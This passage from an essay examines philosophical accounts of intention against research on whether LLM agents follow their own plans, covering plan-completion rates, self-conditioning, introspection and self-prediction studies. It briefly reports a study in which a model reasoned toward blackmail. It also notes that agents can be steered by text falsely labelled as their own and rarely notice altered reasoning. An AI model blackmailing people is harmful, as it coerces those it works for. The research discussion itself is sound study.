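Oota and colleagues studied plans that the agents had written themselves, which is closer to the coding agent's situation. Three models worked on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and on software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Each agent wrote a plan and then chose its actions one at a time. The plan was in its context, but nothing forced the agent to follow it.

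A program then checked whether the agent had followed the plan. It ignored any part of the plan that did not describe an action, and passed a run only if all the remaining steps appeared among the agent's actions in the planned order. The agent could do other things in between. For example, one plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit a second countertop before it found the mug, which the rules allow. The program checked only whether the agent attempted each action, not whether the action succeeded.

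| Runs that followed the whole plan in order | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The figures above come from Oota and colleagues' detailed results, which differ from the paper's summary figures in two places. The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for three of the benchmarks, which omits Gemma's 12.1% on software bugs, and the discussion gives 66 to 69% for WebArena.

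On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed longer plans much less often. It followed 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, 10% with eight to ten, and 6% of those with more than ten.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with the two judges was 0.31 and 0.34. So the program is about as good as a second human judge, but its exact percentages deserve some caution. Its mistakes also count more against long plans. If it missed 5% of the steps that agents took, an agent that carried out every step of a ten-step plan would pass only 60% of the time.

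This experiment measured how often plans and actions matched. It didn't insert different plans into the same context, so it can't show how much the plans steered the agents. Having a plan made little difference to DeepSeek-V4's success rate, which rose from 44% to 48% on household tasks and fell from 38% to 36% on software bugs. That could be because the plans didn't affect what the agent did, or because they changed its actions without making it more successful.

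Oota and colleagues also tested versions in which a surrounding program enforced the plan. In one, the program broke each task into smaller goals and gave them to the model one at a time, and DeepSeek-V4 completed 84% of the household tasks. A plan enforced this way controls the agent much as a manager controls an employee by handing out one job at a time, so that the employee doesn't need to remember the plan or intend to carry it out.

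Enforcing the plan didn't guarantee that the agent finished it, either. With a fixed plan, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step in 59% of the household tasks but in only 1% of the software tasks. Each run limited how many actions the agent could take, so an agent could follow its plan throughout and still run out of actions before finishing.

### Why long plans rarely survive

Some of the decline with length is simple arithmetic. If an agent carries out each step with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes a plan of n steps with probability rⁿ. At 90% per step, a plan of ten steps succeeds with probability

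0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An agent that carries out each step 90% of the time will complete a five-step plan 59% of the time and a twenty-step plan 12% of the time. To complete 90% of ten-step plans, it would have to carry out each step about 99% of the time.

DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web are roughly what we would expect from an agent that carries out each step 80% of the time. Such an agent would complete about 37% of plans with four or five steps, 23% with six or seven, 13% with eight to ten, and 7% with twelve. DeepSeek-V4's actual figures were 39%, 31%, 10% and 6%. The chance of carrying out a step may still have varied, because harder tasks tend to need longer plans, and one missed step on a website can make the next ones impossible.

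An agent can have good grounds for predicting its next step but poor grounds for predicting that it will carry out its whole plan. If it completes 90% of its steps, it can reasonably be 90% confident that it will run the tests next, but it should be only 35% confident that it will carry out all ten steps as written.

A person with ten errands may also expect to do each of them and still expect to miss at least one. This is awkward for cognitivists, who explain why intentions should be consistent by appealing to the need for consistent beliefs. If she believes outright that she will do each errand, and also that she won't do them all, her beliefs contradict each other, yet her list seems sensible. Degrees of belief avoid the contradiction, since she can be 90% confident of doing each errand and only 35% confident of doing all ten. But a cognitivist who gives this answer has to treat most ordinary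 intentions as partial.

### Changing a plan for a good reason

An agent that departs from its plan may still have intended to carry it out. A person who cancels a picnic because of a storm did intend to have the picnic. Similarly, if the tests show that the fault is in another file, the coding agent should drop the step "then edit the configuration file". Bratman claims only that intentions resist reconsideration, so an agent can still drop one when circumstances change.

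The program that Oota and colleagues used counts every missing step against the agent, whatever the reason. This is especially misleading for plans that list alternatives. In one household task, the plan had steps for both finding a tomato in the fridge and finding it on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge and then took the tomato from the countertop, so it had no reason to carry out the remaining fridge steps.

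They also had a language model judge how much of its plan each agent completed, and told the judge to accept valid revisions. In the version where the agent revised its plan as it went along, all three models completed every step of every household plan. But a plan is easy to complete if the agent can rewrite it after each step, so a count that accepts revisions this freely doesn't measure how well an agent keeps to its intentions. A count that forbids all revision doesn't measure this either.

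A better measure would separate departures that have a good reason from those that don't. An engineer could let the agent write its plan, then show it either news that makes a step pointless or several pages of irrelevant error messages. A sensible agent should drop the step after the news and keep it after the error messages. GPT-5 mini sometimes seems to depart from a plan for a good reason, since it skips reproducing easy bugs and follows the plan more closely on hard ones.

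Agents can also stick to old notes that are no longer true. In the experiment with locked files, Mouseli and Moayedi looked at cases where an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its old note, and in 10 when it couldn't. When it reasoned again before acting, it responded more to the event but still moved the file in 21 cases. An old plan could mislead an agent in the same way.

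Philosophers and computer scientists have long held that a rational agent should drop an intention once it can't be achieved. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested models on 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. The models recognised an impossible task less than 10% of the time, although they almost never gave up on a possible one. They may therefore have persisted with possible tasks because they weren't checking whether their plans could work, rather than out of commitment.

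### What the rates mean for each account

For an inferentialist, an agent's record of carrying out its plans is a premise from which it can infer what it will do. From its results on Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 could infer that it will probably carry out one of its shortest plans, and that it will almost certainly not carry out a plan of more than ten steps exactly as written. The inference works just as well if the plan has no effect on what the agent does, provided that the agent's record is as good.

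Harman's and Velleman's accounts require plans to affect what agents do, and the evidence for this is fairly encouraging. Swapping or adding text often changes what a model does next, and removing a step from a plan changes how often an agent takes that step. Epistemic freedom requires more, because whichever plan the agent wrote would have to come true. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before patching them even when its plan put patching first. Developers wrote that plan, but if the agent's own plans had no more influence than this, it would not be free to predict either order, because only the order it was going to follow anyway would be a correct prediction.

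A reliabilist can't count a belief as knowledge if the process that produced it is usually wrong, and on three of the four benchmarks the whole plan usually failed the check. Beliefs about the next step might still qualify, but if the rate for Mind2Web is about 80% per step, that is low for knowledge. Someone whose train runs four days out of five would hardly say she knows it will run tomorrow. Setiya would also require that the agent succeed because of its know-how, which a high success rate can't show by itself.

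For Bratman, a low rate of completion matters less, because people can plan without believing that they will succeed. It matters more that the plan keeps organising the agent's work, and the fact that reminders help suggests that it does this less well as the context fills up. A person who needs to look at her list every few minutes may still intend to do what is on it. But an agent that has lost track of its plan may not check it, and the reminders helped because the harness supplied them unprompted.

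The rates show less about the views of Anscombe and Hieronymi, which depend on what the agent treats as a reason or a mistake. In one relevant test, Oota and colleagues asked the models to choose a type of plan for each task, and compared those choices with the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. The shuffled choices would have led to about as much success, so there is no reliable sign that the models based their choices on what suited each task.

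## Whether a model's own plan steers it differently from other text

Besides its own plan, a coding agent's context usually contains other sentences about what will happen next. The user may have written, "You'll probably want to run the tests first," and another agent may have left a note saying, "I will edit the configuration file." If such sentences steer the agent as strongly as its own plan does, there is little reason to single out the plan as an intention, and Bratman's promiscuity problem applies in full.

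Philosophical accounts of intention are about people, but they suggest different predictions for language models. On Velleman's account, agents have a drive to do what they expect to do, so their own expectations should steer them more than other people's do, perhaps even when they have no desire to fulfil those expectations. Harman's later account and Setiya's imply that a plan should guide the agent in a way that a mere forecast of the same action does not. Grice and Paul would agree that the forecast does not guide the agent, since they think the belief that one will act plays no part in producing the action. Bratman would expect the agent's own plan to be harder to displace than somebody else's suggestion. A sceptic would expect each sentence to steer the model towards whatever usually follows such sentences in the documents it learned from.

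### What makes a plan the model's own

A language model's output depends only on its weights and the text in its context, so who wrote a sentence makes no difference by itself. A person may remember which of two identical shopping lists she wrote, but a model can distinguish its own sentence from another model's only by something in the context, such as a label, the sentence's position, or wording it would have been unlikely to choose.

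Labels can have a large effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude, showed them advice that supposedly came from another model, and then asked for a final answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the rest "xx" replaced it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted its answer, these figures rose to 39.2% and 85.0%.

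In one easy task, the model had to choose the even number out of two, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model dropped the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it had been replaced, compared with 8.8% when it was the model's own, so the model wasn't simply copying what it saw. In the latitude task, the model no longer favored the visible answer when the researchers said that another model had given it.

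*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar effect for moral judgements. When a prompt presented a position as the model's own past judgement, GPT-4o committed to it 90% of the time, compared with 29% when the prompt presented the same position as someone else's suggestion. The figures were 80% and 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 100% and 47% for Qwen-2.5. The effect depended on the word "your" and was much weaker in newer models. The models also defended planted positions that they had not initially favoured.

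So a model may stick to a judgement because the text presents it as the model's own. An engineer could perhaps make an agent follow someone else's plan by writing "your plan" above it. Similarly, a woman whose friends convince her that she promised to come may feel obliged to go. But she might later remember that she made no such promise, whereas the model has no record except the text.

*Thought Branches* instead varied who actually wrote the inserted sentences. Sentences that raised doubts or ethical concerns about blackmail had almost no effect on the outcome when they came from a person, another model, or the same model in a different run. Sentences that the model produced during the run had a much larger effect, and in some cases the blackmail stopped altogether. Sentences from the model's other runs left the nearby reasoning unaffected 27.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for another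 model's sentences and 11.4% for those the model produced during the run.

How well a sentence fits what comes before it therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it. Liu and colleagues likewise found that extra steps in a supplied plan were particularly likely to do harm when they didn't suit the model's own way of solving problems. An agent's plan will usually fit its context well, because the agent wrote it there. This gives the plan an advantage over most other text, so not all text steers the model equally. But fitting the context doesn't make something an intention, since a good forecast also fits its context.

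### Errors that make further errors likelier

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

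To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also became less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model that outputs the most likely continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

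Nobody intends this effect, and the model doesn't have to predict it. The insomniac expects to stay awake, whereas the history here contains wrong totals but no prediction of more. The model didn't have to make the errors itself, because the researchers wrote them in. If an agent follows the record of what it has supposedly done in this way, the same tendency may explain some of its success in following its plans.

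Reasoning seems to remove the effect, at least on this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. One explanation the researchers offer is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, makes it less likely to continue whatever it has read. If so, such a model should also be less likely to fulfil "I will probably get this wrong".

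But these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned, so they may have avoided the errors by ignoring the past. An agent with a plan can't ignore its past, because it has to disregard its mistakes and still be guided by "I will run the tests first". The adding task doesn't test whether a model can do both.

### Words that a model disowns

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced experiments on whether its Claude models can do the same, and Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them in full. In one, Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but filled in Claude's answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude typically replied that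 the word was an accident.

Lindsey next added the activation pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations at the sentence it read before the word appeared. Claude became more likely to say that it had meant the word, and in the published examples it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In tests on 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and adding the right pattern only after the word had appeared had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

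Claude's reply therefore depended partly on what its earlier activations had prepared it to say, not only on how odd the word looked. This is some of the best evidence that a model can distinguish what it was going to do from what merely appears in its turn. However, Claude invented a reason for saying the word, which someone who knew why she had said it wouldn't have to do.

The comparison may also misidentify who wrote a word. Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word, so a model that checks words against its earlier activations might classify a word it produced as someone else's. It might also classify a word that someone else typed as its own, if the model was likely to produce that word anyway.

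Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B settles on a topic before it starts to answer a request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", it was less sure of the words that followed than when the user had asked about haggis. When they asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, it gave "yes" a probability of 56 to 99% across five subjects. When they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a request about the inserted topic, that probability fell to 16% for one subject and below 1% for the other four, although the text of the answer had not changed.

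The researchers also compared five models and found that each continued its own text with more confidence than text by any of the others. The gap was close to zero in very small models. In the two model families where they checked, it was absent before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But greater confidence about the next word doesn't show that a model follows its own plan more closely. The researchers also didn't test agents, whose contexts alternate between their own text and the output of tools.

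Critics have focused on a related experiment by Lindsey, in which Claude had to report whether anyone had inserted a "thought" into its activations and what it was about. Opus 4.1 did both correctly about 20% of the time. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found that models can detect inserted thoughts, with no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the result in open models, but these models often noticed something unusual and couldn't say what it was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even accurate detection is more than sensitivity to irregularity.

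This objection only partly applies to the experiment with "bread", because the pattern for an unrelated word is also an irregularity and had less effect. But Claude could still be comparing a word with what it was likely to say, without representing anything as an intention.

Models are much worse at noticing changes to longer passages. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered the reasoning of four open models in half of the cases and warned them that it might have changed. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at identifying the altered cases, and often no better, even when half of the reasoning was missing or had been replaced with another model's. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. The models could often locate an added irrelevant step, with success rates from 42.5 to 89.5%, but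 almost never a reworded or missing one.

The models were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. This suggests that an agent would usually follow a sensible plan that someone had substituted for its own. A person who found an unfamiliar plan in her diary might follow it too, but she would probably wonder how it got there.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

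If inferentialism is right, an agent can predict itself better than a well-informed engineer only by using internal numbers the engineer hasn't examined. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for such an advantage. They trained a model to answer questions about its own replies, such as what the second character of a reply would be. They then trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first.

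Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama 70B did, with 49.4% accuracy compared with 36.6%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for long replies. For example, when models were asked to name the main character of a story they would write, they did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Llama 70B was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would change Llama's answers (74.5% accuracy against 76.5%). Running tests, reading the results and editing a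 file is more like writing a story than producing one word, so an agent may have little advantage in predicting how its own plans will turn out.

More recent results are mixed:

- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. Each predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself.
- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records and reached 0.28.
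- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared models that judged their own temperature setting with models that judged it from the same text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), judging oneself gave no advantage.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite for explanations. A model's explanations of its own answers did more to help others predict its behaviour than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones.
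- In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own internal features from fewer examples than Qwen3-8B needed to describe Llama's. With 0.8% of the examples, Llama reached 71 to 89% of its final performance on four measures, and Qwen reached 24 to 66% of its own.

Models may therefore have some special access to their internal workings, but they don't reliably use it to predict their own behaviour better. This matters most to an inferentialist, for whom knowing what one will do means forecasting it well. It matters less to Anscombe. A husband may be better than his wife at predicting whether she will go running on Sunday, but if she decides to go, she knows it in a way that he does not. An agent that predicted itself best by working out its replies in advance might still know them only as an observer would.

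### An experiment that would separate the views

To test the accounts against each other, an engineer could vary who wrote a sentence and whether it is a plan or a forecast. The plan would be "I will run the tests first" and the forecast "The agent will probably run the tests first". For each author and form, she would also need a version that puts the edit first. She could then measure steering as

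P(tests first | tests-first sentence) − P(tests first | edit-first sentence)

She should sample the agent's own sentences from it at that point in the task, and the others from a different model in the same situation. Labels also have effects, so she should run another version that keeps the words identical and changes only the label, from "your note" to "another agent's note". The forecast might steer less just because it contains "probably", so she should also include "I will probably run the tests first".

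The figures below are invented, and show steering in percentage points.

| Result | Own plan | Own forecast | Other's plan | Other's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences steer alike | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the author matters | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the form matters | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| The agent's own plan stands out | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If all the sentences steered alike, the promiscuity problem would apply in full, and the agent's plans would not have the special role that Harman and Setiya give to intentions. If only the author mattered, the agent would have something like Velleman's general drive, with the drawback that its own forecast "The agent will probably break the program" would pull it towards breaking the program. If only the form mattered, the agent would distinguish planning from forecasting but would follow anyone's plan.

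The accounts of Setiya, Bratman and the later Harman fit best with a result in which the agent's own plan steers it differently from other text. Grice and Paul could accept that result too, since the forecast would add little. A sceptic could reply that people in documents carry out their own plans more often than other people's, and that the model has learned this pattern. So the result would answer the promiscuity problem without showing that the agent believes anything.

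With 1,000 runs per sentence, a ten-point difference in steering would be more than three times the standard error, so it would probably not be due to chance.

A separate model should also read each context, along with a record of the agent's behaviour in similar runs, and forecast which step will come first. The engineer should ask the agent for its own forecast in a copy of the run, so that its answer can't affect what it does. If the outside model did as well as the agent after every kind of sentence, the agent would seem to know nothing about its next step that a good reader couldn't infer. If the agent did better only after its own plans, its forecasts would depend on something connected with planning that the outside model couldn't infer from the text. If the agent did better after every kind of sentence, that would suggest it is generally familiar with its own tendencies, as in Binder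 and colleagues' results for short replies.

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment. Kumaran and colleagues and *Beyond Sycophancy* varied whom the judgement in the text was attributed to, *Thought Branches* varied who actually wrote the text, and Binder and colleagues compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with predictions made by other models. Each study used a different task, and none tested an agent carrying out a plan with tools. The comparison between a plan and a forecast of the same action has received the least attention, although the dispute about promiscuity depends on it. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that a forecast of failure would have some effect on a model that answers without reasoning first, and perhaps little on one that reasons.
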